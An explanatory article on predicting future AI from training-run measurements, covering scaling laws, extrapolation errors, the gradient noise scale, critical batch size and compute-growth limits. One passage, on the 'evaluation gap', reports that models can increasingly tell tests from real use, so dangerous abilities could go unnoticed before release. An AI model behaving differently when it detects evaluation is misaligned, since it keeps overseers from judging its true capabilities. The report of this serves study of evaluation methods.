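# Predicting future AI from measurements of training runs: methods, accuracy and limits

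## What is measured during training, and what people try to predict from it

In December 2018, Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei of OpenAI published *How AI training scales*, a short article about the gradient noise scale. This number can be computed while a neural network is training, and it indicates how many examples the training run can usefully process in parallel. At the end of the article, they wrote that "a central challenge of AI policy" would be to work out how to use measures like this one to predict the characteristics of future AI systems, and then to devise policies that raise the benefits of the technology and limit its harms.

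Researchers train systems small enough to be cheap, measure some quantity as the systems grow, and extend the pattern to a system that nobody has built yet. Companies use these forecasts to decide what to train. The patterns may carry over because successive systems have often differed mainly in size. Bowman (2023) points out in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that OpenAI's GPT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 have nearly the same design, but GPT-3 took roughly 20,000 times as much computation to train as the original GPT. The original could label simple texts, while GPT-3 was useful for a wide range of language tasks.

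### How a training run works

A neural network is a set of simple numerical units arranged in connected layers. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes training as adjusting the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. The weights make up nearly all of the network's *parameters*, of which a large language model has billions. The model's training text is split into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.

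The first and usually most expensive stage is *pretraining*. The model receives a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Bowman compares the task to autocomplete. The *loss* is the average error on this task. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit, or 0.69 nats (the same quantity in natural logarithms). A probability of one eighth gives a loss of 3 bits, or 2.08 nats. Researchers usually report the loss on text that was not in the training data. It cannot fall to zero, because the preceding text does not always determine the next word.

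Training software adjusts the parameters using a *gradient*, which lists how much the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. Computing the gradient over the whole training set at every step would take far too long, so the software makes a noisy estimate from a *batch*, a small sample of the data. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with the next batch. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate, and many machines can share the work of processing it.

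*Compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For language models it is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token to make the prediction and about four more to compute the gradient. The largest model in Delphi, an open series of training runs by the research team Marin, has 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. The formula gives 9 × 10²² FLOP, close to the 10²³ that the team reports. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated that the largest run it knew of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 5,000 times as much as Delphi's largest run.

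Before a run starts, engineers choose its *hyperparameters*, such as the batch size and the learning rate (how far the parameters move at each step). A forecaster who tunes small runs carelessly may miss a real pattern. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted a trend to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one of 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of hyperparameters at each size, no regular pattern appeared. With 16 they still could not estimate one reliably. With 64 the pattern was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models were more sensitive to these choices. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

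Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. *Post-training* turns it into something people can use. Developers may train it further on chosen examples, or apply reinforcement learning, in which the model gets a reward for good outputs and a penalty for bad ones. Human raters can judge the outputs, as can automatic checks in mathematics and programming. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation during use. Most forecasting formulas describe pretraining loss, so they don't cover a growing part of what makes released systems capable.

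### Power laws

The pattern that researchers most often find is a power law, y = a·x^(−b). Its defining property is that multiplying x by a fixed factor always multiplies y by another fixed factor. Suppose that the part of the loss which training can remove stands at 1 nat after 10¹⁸ FLOP and falls by 20% with every tenfold increase in compute:

| Compute (FLOP) | Removable loss (nats) | Log₁₀ of compute | Log₁₀ of removable loss |
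|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.000 | 18 | 0.000 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.800 | 19 | −0.097 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.640 | 20 | −0.194 |
| 10²¹ | 0.512 | 21 | −0.291 |
| 10²² | 0.410 | 22 | −0.388 |

On ordinary axes this is a curve that flattens quickly, and each tenfold increase in x lowers y by less than the last. On logarithmic axes it is a straight line. Taking logarithms of both sides of y = a·x^(−b) gives log y = log a − b·log x, which is a line with slope −b. Here b is 0.097, so log y falls by 0.097 each time log x rises by 1.

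Much of the appeal of straight lines is that they are easy to extend. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes lines of this sort that hold over several orders of magnitude with only tiny deviations. A *scaling law* is a formula of this family fitted to real training runs.

Real loss also has a floor, the *irreducible loss*, which makes the straight line curve. With a floor of 1.7 nats, the total loss in the example would be 2.70, 2.50, 2.34, 2.21, 2.11, and the logarithms of these values no longer fall in equal steps. Researchers can't observe the floor directly, so they have to infer it together with the slope from how the curve bends. Over a short range, several combinations of floor and slope can produce similar curves.

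### Interpolation and extrapolation

Estimating the loss at 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP from the table is *interpolation*, because there are measurements on both sides. Estimating it at 10²⁵ FLOP is *extrapolation*, as is any statement about a future, larger system. The *extrapolation distance* is the compute of the target run divided by that of the largest *pilot run* (a small run used in the fit). In this case it is 1,000.

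*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this reduces accuracy. The team trained a grid of 134 language models of up to 4.9 billion parameters, fitted the standard scaling formula to part of the grid, and checked it on runs left out of the fit. The average error was 0.81% inside the tested range. It was 5.17% for three runs that had both more parameters and more data than any in the fit, at roughly ten times the compute of the grid's largest run. When the team fitted only the lower-compute runs along the edges of the grid, the two errors were 2.19% and 14.63%. In the worked example above, a tenfold increase in compute lowers the total loss by about 5%, so a 5% error can hide the entire effect. The team's revised formula cut the 5.17% error to 0.70%, but on a second collection of runs, its error far outside the range was 2.31%, barely better than the standard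 formula's 2.46%.

Curves that fit the pilot runs equally well can give very different predictions for larger runs. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published series of runs, fitted each in the usual way, and then searched for other curves that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the curves disagreed about how much compute a given loss would require, by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Part of this spread arose because the fitting software had stopped short of the best available fit. Better software does not always remove the spread. On artificial data, two curves whose fitting error was provably within 1% of the optimum still differed by a factor of about 75. The factors are large partly because the curves are so flat (in the worked example, 14 times the compute lowers the removable loss by less than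 a quarter), but a compute budget based on these curves is still uncertain by the full factor.

A run of a size that has already been tested is also outside the tested range if it uses different data or a different training method.

### From a statistic to an effect on society

The 2018 article called for predictions about the characteristics of future systems, and policymakers most want to know how those systems will affect people. Forecasting those effects takes four steps: predicting a larger run's loss from a statistic of small runs, its benchmark scores (results on fixed sets of test questions) from its loss, its behaviour in use from those scores, and its effects on society from that behaviour. Each step needs its own evidence, so success at predicting loss is not enough.

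Small errors in predicted loss can become larger errors in predicted benchmark scores. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tested two-step forecasts on the Delphi models, first using compute to predict a measure of how well the model predicts text, then using an S-shaped curve to convert that measure to accuracy. The curve fitted well, but the forecasts from the first step drifted for the larger models, and even slight errors in them greatly changed the predicted accuracy. Individual skills can also appear abruptly in larger models. Ganguli and colleagues cite three-digit addition in GPT-3 models, where accuracy was less than 1% in every version below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. They compare this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. Loss is an average over a very wide range of text, and addition is a tiny part of that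 text. Bowman concluded that a laboratory paying for a larger model is "buying a mystery box", because it can expect valuable new abilities without knowing which.

Benchmark scores are a less reliable guide to how models perform in real use than they seem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evaluation gap" and gives several causes. Some tests are out of date, some cover a narrow set of tasks, and some contain questions that were already in the training data. Models can also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. And people find uses that no test covered. Bowman notes that researchers only discovered GPT-3's ability to reason step by step on request several months after its broad release. The makers of the video game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, and players soon got it to discuss any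 topic they liked.

An AI system's effects on society also depend on factors such as adoption, infrastructure and institutions, so the same model can have different consequences in two countries. Some economists expect new jobs to offset the losses, while others expect widespread automation to reduce employment and wages significantly. No measurement taken during training helps resolve that disagreement. Evidence about social effects also takes time to collect, and the systems keep changing in the meantime. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the resulting "evidence dilemma", in which early action may be misdirected but waiting may leave people exposed.

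In 2018, OpenAI researchers moved rather quickly from experiments on batch size to a claim about AI capabilities. They inferred that harder tasks and stronger models would allow more parallel training, that compute could therefore keep growing fast, and that rapid increases in capabilities were possible. The inference was reasonable, but they could not tell from the gradient noise scale what those capabilities would be.

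### Conditional and dated forecasts

A *conditional forecast* predicts roughly what the result will be if someone trains a run of a given size with a given recipe. The prediction does not depend on when the run happens. For example, Marin published a forecast of the final loss of its largest Delphi model in advance, based on runs that used 300 times less compute, and the actual loss was within 0.2% of the forecast.

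A *dated forecast* ("by 2028") also requires predicting how soon anyone will have the money and chips for the training run. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. A thousandfold increase takes 4.3 years at fivefold growth, 5.0 years at fourfold and 3.9 years at sixfold. Even with no change in any scaling law, it would take 7.5 years if growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been rising.

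A slowdown of that kind is possible. Leading companies have so far expanded faster than the world's supply of chips, but Epoch AI expects that they may take a much larger share of that supply within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on chip production. Training runs have also been getting longer, by about 1.4 times a year, and Epoch AI estimates that they will reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, though companies could compensate for the limit by using more chips. The 2018 article's growth rate is another reason for caution. It gave a doubling time of 3.5 months for the compute of the largest training runs, or nearly elevenfold growth a year. Over six years, the difference between elevenfold and fivefold growth compounds to a factor of about 100, although the comparison with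 language models is loose because the 2018 figure covered all kinds of machine learning.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much slower growth in compute would delay progress in *time horizon*, the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. They assumed that time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and that improving the algorithms takes experiments that also use compute. If both time horizon and compute have grown at steady rates, as they roughly had since 2019, then halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizon. Using OpenAI's projection of its own spending, which slows after about 2028, they forecast that AI systems would complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033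 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than without the slowdown. The model leaves out the possibility that AI systems speed up research without extra compute, which would make these dates earlier, and they tested its central assumption on only two families of AI models.

Forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone change a good deal. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates how much "effective compute" (compute adjusted for better algorithms) an AI would need before a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It then estimates when that much will be available. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in about three months.

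## A statistic taken inside one run: gradient noise and the limits of parallel training

Like limits on money and chips, the need to train in sequential steps could slow the growth of training runs. Each step has to wait for the one before it, because the new gradient depends on the parameters that the last step produced. A company with ten times as many chips therefore cannot take ten steps at once, but it can make each batch ten times as large and divide the work among the chips, a method called *data parallelism*. Beyond some size, though, a larger batch improves the gradient estimate hardly enough to justify the extra computation.

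In 2018 researchers had little basis for predicting where that point lay. They had trained image classifiers with batches of tens of thousands of images, and agents for the video game Dota 2 with batches of more than a million observations, but they had chosen these sizes mostly by trial and error. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018), the technical paper behind OpenAI's article of that December, proposed predicting the limit from one number measured during a single run.

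### Deriving the noise scale

The argument is easiest to follow for a network with one parameter. Near the parameter's current value, the loss curve is roughly a parabola with slope g and curvature h (the rate at which the slope changes). If training moves the parameter downhill by εg, where ε is the learning rate, the loss changes by about −εg² + ½ε²hg². The first term is the decrease from moving downhill, and the second is the increase from overshooting. The increase grows with the square of ε, so beyond a certain learning rate it outweighs the extra decrease, and the best learning rate is 1/h.

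In practice, the training software can only estimate g from a batch of B examples. If the slopes of individual examples have variance σ², the estimate has variance σ²/B. On average over the possible batches, the gain is still εg², but the term subtracted from it rises to ½ε²h(g² + σ²/B). The best learning rate and the progress it makes both shrink by the factor 1/(1 + (σ²/g²)/B).

The ratio σ²/g² is called the noise scale. If the average slope is 2 and the variance across examples is 400, the noise scale is 100. A step with a batch of 10 then makes 9% of the progress that a step with a perfect gradient would make, a batch of 100 makes 50%, and a batch of 1,000 makes 91%. The first tenfold increase in batch size multiplies progress per step by 5.5, and the second by only 1.8.

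A real network has billions of parameters, so the gradient G is a long list of slopes. The variance becomes a covariance matrix Σ, and the curvature becomes a matrix H, the Hessian, which records how each slope changes as each parameter moves. For a step in any direction V, the same expansion of the loss L around the parameters θ is

L(θ − εV) ≈ L(θ) − εGᵀV + ½ε²VᵀHV

With the true gradient (V = G), the best learning rate is εmax = |G|²/(GᵀHG). With a noisy gradient from a batch of size B, the expected loss after the step is

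L(θ) − ε|G|² + ½ε²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Minimising this over ε gives

εbest = εmax/(1 + Bnoise/B), where Bnoise = tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG)

The expected improvement in the loss follows the same pattern. It equals the most that a single step could achieve, ½|G|⁴/(GᵀHG), divided by (1 + Bnoise/B). The Hessian weights the noise, so noise matters more in directions of high curvature, where overshooting raises the loss more.

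Computing with the Hessian is expensive. If the curvature were the same in every direction, it would cancel, as h did in the case of one parameter, and leave

Bsimple = tr(Σ)/|G|²

The simple form of the gradient noise scale is the total variance of the gradient across examples, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. It assumes that the loss has equal curvature in every direction. McCandlish and colleagues called this assumption unrealistic, but they used the simple form for most of their measurements.

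The simple form takes almost no extra computation to measure, because each machine already computes a gradient on its own share of the batch before the machines pool their results. The squared length of a batch's gradient averages |G|² + tr(Σ)/B. Suppose eight machines process 1,000 examples each, and the squared length averages 9 before pooling and 2 after it. These two averages give |G|² = 1 and tr(Σ) = 8,000, so the noise scale, tr(Σ)/|G|², is 8,000. Single measurements vary a lot, so researchers average the estimates of |G|² and tr(Σ) separately over many steps before dividing.

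McCandlish and colleagues admitted that the derivation contains "many unfounded assumptions", and they listed six weaknesses:

- It finds the best next step, and a series of steps that are each the best in the short term may not be the best way through a whole run.
- In directions of high curvature, parameters often swing back and forth instead of descending steadily, so real progress differs from the formula.
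- The simple form is inaccurate to the extent that curvature varies between directions.
- It assumes that the engineers have found the best learning rate for each batch size.
- It ignores all terms in the expansion beyond the second order.
- It concerns the loss on the training data, and large batches might harm performance on new data.

The assumption about the learning rate is the one most likely to cause measurement errors. In a test, the team cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size sixteenfold for a short stretch of training. The noise scale rose sixteenfold, then returned to roughly its old value when they restored the settings. Measuring the noise scale in a badly tuned run therefore gives a misleading result.

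### Trading time for data

These formulas describe one step. Over a whole run, if each step makes 1/(1 + Bcrit/B) of the greatest possible progress, the run needs (1 + Bcrit/B) times as many steps. The number of examples processed is the number of steps multiplied by the batch size. This gives two equations:

S = Smin(1 + Bcrit/B)

E = Emin(1 + B/Bcrit)

A run takes S steps and processes E examples to reach a chosen loss. Smin is the smallest number of steps that would suffice, using an enormous batch, and Emin is the smallest number of examples, using very small batches. The *critical batch size*, Bcrit, is Emin/Smin, and the theory predicts that it roughly equals the noise scale averaged over the run.

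| Batch size | Steps | Examples (and compute) |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of critical | 11 × minimum | 1.1 × minimum |
| Critical | 2 × minimum | 2 × minimum |
| Ten times critical | 1.1 × minimum | 11 × minimum |

Raising the batch from one tenth of the critical size to the critical size cuts the number of steps by more than four fifths and uses 82% more compute. Another tenfold increase cuts the number of steps by a further 45% but multiplies the compute by 5.5. Training still works above the critical batch size, and a company in a great hurry might choose to go beyond it, but further speedups there take disproportionately more compute.

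### The experiments of 2018

To check the prediction, the team measured critical batch sizes directly, which took many training runs. For each task they trained at a wide range of batch sizes, and at each size they tried a grid of learning rates, widening the grid whenever the best value lay at its edge. They then set a series of performance targets, which for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, were eight error rates between 20% and 0.4%. For each target, they picked the run that reached it fastest at each batch size, and fitted the trade-off curve to those runs to obtain Emin/Smin. They measured the noise scale from one well-tuned run per task.

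The table gives their results for whole training runs. The last column is the noise scale divided by the critical batch size, so a perfect prediction would give a value of 1.

| Task | Critical batch size | Simple noise scale | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying handwritten digits (MNIST) | 200 | 900 | 4.5 |
| Classifying house numbers (SVHN) | 500 | 4,000 | 8 |
| Classifying small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 900 | 2,000 | 2.2 |
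| Classifying photographs (ImageNet) | 15,000 | 30,000 | 2 |
| Reproducing house numbers (autoencoder) | 40 | 2 | 0.05 |
| The same, with added randomness (variational autoencoder) | 200 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Predicting text (Billion Word), in tokens | 100,000 | 150,000 | 1.5 |
| Seven Atari games, in frames | 400 to 8,000 | 1,000 to 20,000 | about 2.5 |
| Dota 2, one against one, in frames | 3,000,000 | 300,000 | 0.1 |
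| Dota 2, five against five, in frames | over 8,000,000 (estimate) | 24,000,000 | unknown |

The team reported that the noise scale predicted critical batch sizes, which ranged from about 20 to over 10 million, to within an order of magnitude. This holds for most of the tasks, but for the two autoencoders the noise scale was 20 times too low. It was still a real achievement to predict, from one measurement that takes little compute, that Dota agents could use batches thousands of times larger than Atari agents could. The ratios in the table span a factor of 160, more than the "about an order of magnitude" that the paper gives for the variation between tasks. The team had no explanation for the differences.

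The top of the range is also less certain. Full sweeps on five-against-five Dota would have taken too much compute, so the team used the batch size with which OpenAI was already training its agents as a lower bound on the critical batch size. The largest critical batch size they measured was 3 million, for one-against-one Dota, and the noise scale underestimated it by a factor of ten.

Some of the error probably comes from the simple noise scale treating all directions in parameter space alike. On SVHN, the team also measured the full noise scale, which uses the Hessian, and it was closer to the critical batch size.

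They found two regularities that mattered for their forecasts. First, the noise scale typically grew tenfold or more during a run. OpenAI's article explains this with an image classifier, which might begin by learning edges and textures that appear in nearly every picture. A few pictures show the full variety of these, so a large batch is redundant. When the classifier later learns to recognise cats and dogs, it can look at many more pictures before they start to repeat each other. Second, language models of three different sizes had about the same noise scale whenever they had the same loss. The larger models ended with a higher noise scale, apparently because they reached a lower loss.

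### Does the statistic work for today's language models?

OpenAI used the noise scale when it trained GPT-3, but modern language models break two of the assumptions in the derivation. The derivation assumes that each training step follows the plain gradient, but engineers train these models with Adam, an optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes) that rescales the step for each parameter separately. The derivation also assumes that the loss has the same curvature in every direction, but in these models the curvature varies greatly.

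Merrill, Arora and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI therefore measured the critical batch size directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025). They took saved copies of the institute's OLMo language models from different points in training. From each copy they started several branches with different batch sizes, scaled the learning rate by the square root of the change in batch size (the usual rule for Adam), and trained each branch on 2 billion more tokens. They defined the critical batch size as the largest one whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss at smaller sizes. It began near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens, in models of both 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The simple noise scale was too low by several orders of magnitude, and in the 7-billion-parameter model it did not follow the same trend.

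A much larger set of measurements is more favorable to the noise scale. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) published 433 training runs of image classifiers, language models and image generators with 11 million to 1 billion parameters. The noise scale followed the general trend of the critical batch size in all three groups. It was too low for the language models and image generators and too high for the classifiers, which matches the direction of the errors for image models in 2018, but it was not wrong by orders of magnitude.

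The two teams were partly measuring different things. The 2018 definition put the critical batch size at the point where efficiency falls to 50%. Aach and colleagues allowed an overhead of only 20%, and when they switched to the 50% definition, the gap for classifiers largely closed. Merrill and colleagues tested whether the loss recovers after a change of batch size, which, as Aach and colleagues point out, is closer to finding the largest batch that does no lasting damage. That test should give a larger number, but the difference in definition is unlikely to explain the whole discrepancy, because the mismatch in trend at 7 billion parameters does not depend on where the threshold lies. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a technical report on training software, treats the simple noise scale as a useful intuition for where returns begin to diminish rather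 than an exact estimate, which seems sensible.

The direct measurements showed that the critical batch size starts small and grows, so Merrill and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model with a batch of 1,024 documents, doubling it after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. This schedule took 43% fewer steps than a run that stayed at 1,024, and the final loss was slightly better (2.543 against 2.549). A run that used 4,096 documents from the beginning took 75% fewer steps and ended at 2.551.

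The critical batch size also depends on how engineers train the model. In 2018, other researchers were already training ImageNet classifiers efficiently with batches of 64,000, about four times the limit that McCandlish and colleagues had measured. The difference may have come from newer techniques, such as separate learning rates for each layer. More recent work has focused on Muon, an optimiser that adjusts each layer's update as a whole. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) compares it with AdamW, a standard version of Adam, on a 320-million-parameter language model. Muon's critical batch size was at least as large as AdamW's, and its advantage in loss grew with batch size. *Muon* (2025) reports that Muon needs 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW to reach a given loss, and that this reduction persists or grows beyond the critical batch size.

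The critical batch size is harder to define for a new optimiser. Researchers often plot the number of steps against the batch size and look for the bend where doubling the batch stops halving the steps. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) warns that such a curve can have several bends, none of which is a critical batch size. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) reports that the ranking of optimisers changes with the batch size, even after extensive tuning.

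One experiment in that paper helps explain why the simple noise scale goes wrong. The researchers increased the batch size sixteenfold partway through a run, which made the loss higher than it would have been with small batches. They then kept the small-batch updates in only the 0.001% of directions with the highest curvature. This removed up to 59.5% of the excess loss over the next 8% of training, while doing the same in an equal number of random directions barely helped. Unlike the full form, the simple noise scale gives no special weight to those few high-curvature directions.

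### First forecast: stronger models will tolerate larger batches

In December 2018 OpenAI forecast that future models would be more powerful, and would therefore have a higher noise scale and train well with larger batches. It based this on the growth of the noise scale within runs and on a comparison of three sizes of language model.

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, provide the best test. They trained language models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For each model size, they first trained with a small batch on about 20 tokens per parameter and recorded the final loss. They then counted the steps needed to reach that loss with other batch sizes, up to 16,384 sequences of 512 tokens. They define the critical batch size as the largest one that needs at most 20% more steps than perfect scaling would imply.

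When they enlarged the model and the data together, the critical batch size grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.47. They then varied one at a time to find out which was responsible. When they held the model at 302 million parameters and varied the data from 0.28 to 4 times the usual amount, the critical batch size grew about as much as before. When they held the data at 3.1 billion tokens and enlarged the model, it grew only as the number of parameters to the power 0.087, so a model eight times as large could use a batch 20% larger.

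The forecast was therefore right that larger runs would tolerate larger batches, since companies train larger models on more data. OpenAI's explanation is more doubtful. A larger model trained on the same data reaches a lower loss, so if loss determined the noise scale, and the noise scale determined the critical batch size, Zhang and colleagues' last comparison should have shown a clear increase in critical batch size. Yet Aach and colleagues found, as in 2018, that models of different sizes have roughly the same noise scale at the same loss. Because the match is only rough, it could hide a modest effect of data size, and nobody has yet settled which quantity is the cause.

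Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for their result. As a network becomes wider, its training path approaches a limit. Beyond some width, widening the network further barely changes how it trains at any batch size, so its critical batch size should barely change either. To study the effect of data, they analysed linear regression, a much simpler problem. They found that the critical batch size grows with the amount of data if random noise is the main source of error, but stays at 1 if the main source is that the model has not yet taken enough steps to learn the pattern.

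Their fitted formula for data is

B = 22.91 × D^0.47

where B is in sequences of 512 tokens and D is in millions of tokens. (The paper gives the unit of D as billions, but its own forecasts come out right only with millions.) For 100 billion tokens the paper forecasts a critical batch size of 4,973 sequences, or 2.5 million tokens, so the run takes about 39,000 steps before counting the 20% overhead.

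Suppose the data grows tenfold, to a trillion tokens. The critical batch size grows by a factor of 10^0.47, or 2.95, to 7.5 million tokens. The number of steps is the data divided by the batch size, so it grows by a factor of 10/2.95, or 3.4, to about 133,000. If the model also becomes ten times larger, the run uses 100 times the compute but needs only 3.4 times as many sequential steps. The threshold for overhead makes little difference. With a threshold of 10% instead of 20%, the exponent is 0.48 and the steps grow 3.3-fold. With 50%, it is 0.44 and they grow 3.6-fold.

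However, a trillion tokens is 40 times more than the longest reference runs behind the formula, which used about 25 billion. The formula may not hold that far, because Merrill and colleagues observed a plateau. If the critical batch size stops growing at around 17 million tokens, then beyond that point ten times the data will need ten times the steps. Merrill and colleagues were unsure whether their curve is compatible with a square-root law. The flattening may also be gradual, because the schedule they derived from the curve still doubled the batch between 168 and 503 billion tokens.

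### Second forecast: harder tasks will tolerate larger batches

OpenAI's second argument was that harder tasks have noisier gradients. The noise scale rose from handwritten digits to house numbers to ImageNet. It also rose from the Atari game Pong to five-against-five Dota, two games whose suitable batch sizes differed by a factor of more than 10,000. The team reasoned that examples in a difficult task have less in common, so a large batch contains less repetition. They also expected rare or long-delayed rewards in games to add noise. On this view, training would become easier to parallelise as AI moved on to harder problems.

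McCandlish and colleagues observed that the noise scale was roughly a thousand times higher for Dota than for Atari, but training a Dota agent took far less than a thousand times as many steps. They suggested that much of the extra compute for more powerful models might therefore go into larger batches instead of longer runs.

This forecast is harder to score because "difficulty" was ranked subjectively, not measured. It holds among similar tasks but not across different kinds of task. Reproducing a picture of a house number is arguably harder than naming the digit in it, but the autoencoder that reproduced the picture had a critical batch size of 40, while the classifier that named the digit had one of 500. The team had expected this, since a model that produces a whole image learns more from each example than one that only chooses a label.

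The pattern continued in Aach and colleagues' runs, where image generators could use batches of only a few hundred images, compared with up to tens of thousands for classifiers of tiny photographs. Commercial generators of this kind often have billions of parameters. Part of the contrast comes from the units, because a few hundred images contain tens of thousands of the small patches that the generator processes. Differences in units also make it hard to compare a batch of images with a batch of tokens or game frames. A forecaster who knew only that the next task was "harder" could not tell from these results how large a batch it would allow.

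### Third forecast: training compute can keep growing fast

OpenAI inferred a third forecast from the first two, that "more radical data-parallelism" would be a key driver of continued exponential growth in compute. Compute kept growing exponentially, but at a slower rate than OpenAI had reported in 2018.

Parallel training permitted this growth rather than driving it. Larger batches let a company use more chips, but somebody still has to build the chips and pay for them. Epoch AI has estimated how long parallel training will keep permitting such growth, as part of a study of what might stop training runs from growing before 2030.

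It identifies latency as the limit, meaning the minimum time that a step takes however many chips share the work. A language model's layers run in sequence, and within each layer the chips must finish a calculation and exchange results before starting the next calculation. On a server with eight Nvidia A100 chips, one calculation and exchange takes about 13.7 microseconds. Each layer needs four in the forward direction and four more to compute the gradient, which takes about 110 microseconds per layer. When the exchange extends over many servers, the figure can reach 400 microseconds. The shortest possible duration of a run is the latency per layer times the number of layers times the number of steps.

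The critical batch size limits how far a larger batch can reduce the number of training steps. In its simplest example, Epoch AI calculates the largest model that could finish training in nine months, assuming 20 tokens per parameter, 120 microseconds per layer and a batch of 60 million tokens, the size that people have speculated OpenAI used for GPT-4. The result is a model with 700 trillion parameters, which would need 14 quadrillion tokens and therefore 233 million steps. Nine months contain about 24 million seconds, so each step could take a tenth of a second, enough for roughly 850 layers. The run would use 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. With the slower exchange between servers, the limit falls to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

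Allowing for uncertainty in its inputs, Epoch AI estimates the cap at 2 × 10³⁰ to 2 × 10³² FLOP if the batch stays at 60 million tokens. If the batch can grow as the cube root of the number of parameters, the range is 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP. Epoch AI calls this rule speculative. It comes from a conjecture by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, who started from OpenAI's work on gradient noise and proposed that the batch can grow in inverse proportion to the part of the loss that training can still remove.

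How far the cap can move depends on this assumption. Epoch AI also assumes that the number of layers grows as the cube root of the number of parameters. Under its equations, doubling both the parameters and the data multiplies the minimum duration by 2.5 if the batch is fixed, and by 2 if the batch follows the cube-root rule. If Zhang and colleagues' exponent of 0.47 still held at that scale, the factor would be 1.8, and training runs could grow larger before reaching the limit. If the plateau in the OLMo measurements is general, the fixed-batch factor of 2.5 is the better estimate.

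Engineers could also raise this limit by connecting every server directly to every other, putting more chips in each server, or writing faster communication software. Meta says that such software saved it tens of microseconds when it trained Llama 3.1. They might also build models with fewer layers, since researchers have removed up to half of the middle layers of some trained models with only a small loss of performance.

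Other limits are currently closer than latency. Even the lower end of the latency range, 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, is about 6,000 times the compute of Grok 4's training run and 15 times the 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI considers feasible by 2030. Epoch AI expects electrical power to limit training runs first, followed by chip supply. On this evidence, the third forecast has held up well, and a lack of parallelism will probably not make it fail before the end of the decade.

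### Fourth forecast: capabilities may rise rapidly

Lastly, OpenAI inferred that continued growth in compute made rapid increases in AI capabilities possible "over the next few years". Capabilities did increase rapidly. GPT-2 produced rudimentary text in 2019, and GPT-4, trained with roughly 10,000 times the compute, could solve sophisticated problems in 2023. But the forecast depended on a belief that more compute produces more capable systems, and the gradient noise measurements provide no evidence for or against that belief.

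The noise scale measures how much the examples in a batch differ in the direction they would move the parameters. If the task resembled those already studied, someone who knew the noise scale of a run in progress could estimate, to within a factor of about ten, how many examples the developer can usefully process at once. Combined with the speed of the chips, this gives a rough idea of how many chips the developer can use and how soon the run could finish, which would be valuable to a competitor or regulator.

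The noise scale is a poor guide to what the finished system can do. It was 30,000 for the ImageNet classifier, which labels photographs, and reached a comparable 20,000 for the Atari agents, which play video games. It can also change sixteenfold within a run when an engineer alters the learning rate, even though the model has hardly changed.

Even among nearly identical models, the one trained more efficiently can perform slightly worse. The OLMo run with the growing batch had a lower final loss than the small-batch run, but Merrill and colleagues found that the small-batch model was a little better at predicting the correct answers to standard test questions. It scored 1.000 bits per byte of text against 1.008, where lower is better. Both differences are tiny and come from single runs, so they may be due to chance.

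## Controlled series of small runs: how a loss forecast is made

To forecast how good a finished model will be, researchers train a series of small models that differ only in size and amount of data, and record the loss of each. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, who had proposed the noise scale, helped to establish this method. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained language models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The loss followed a power law in the number of parameters, in the amount of data and in compute. With ample data, doubling the number of parameters reduced the loss by about 5%.

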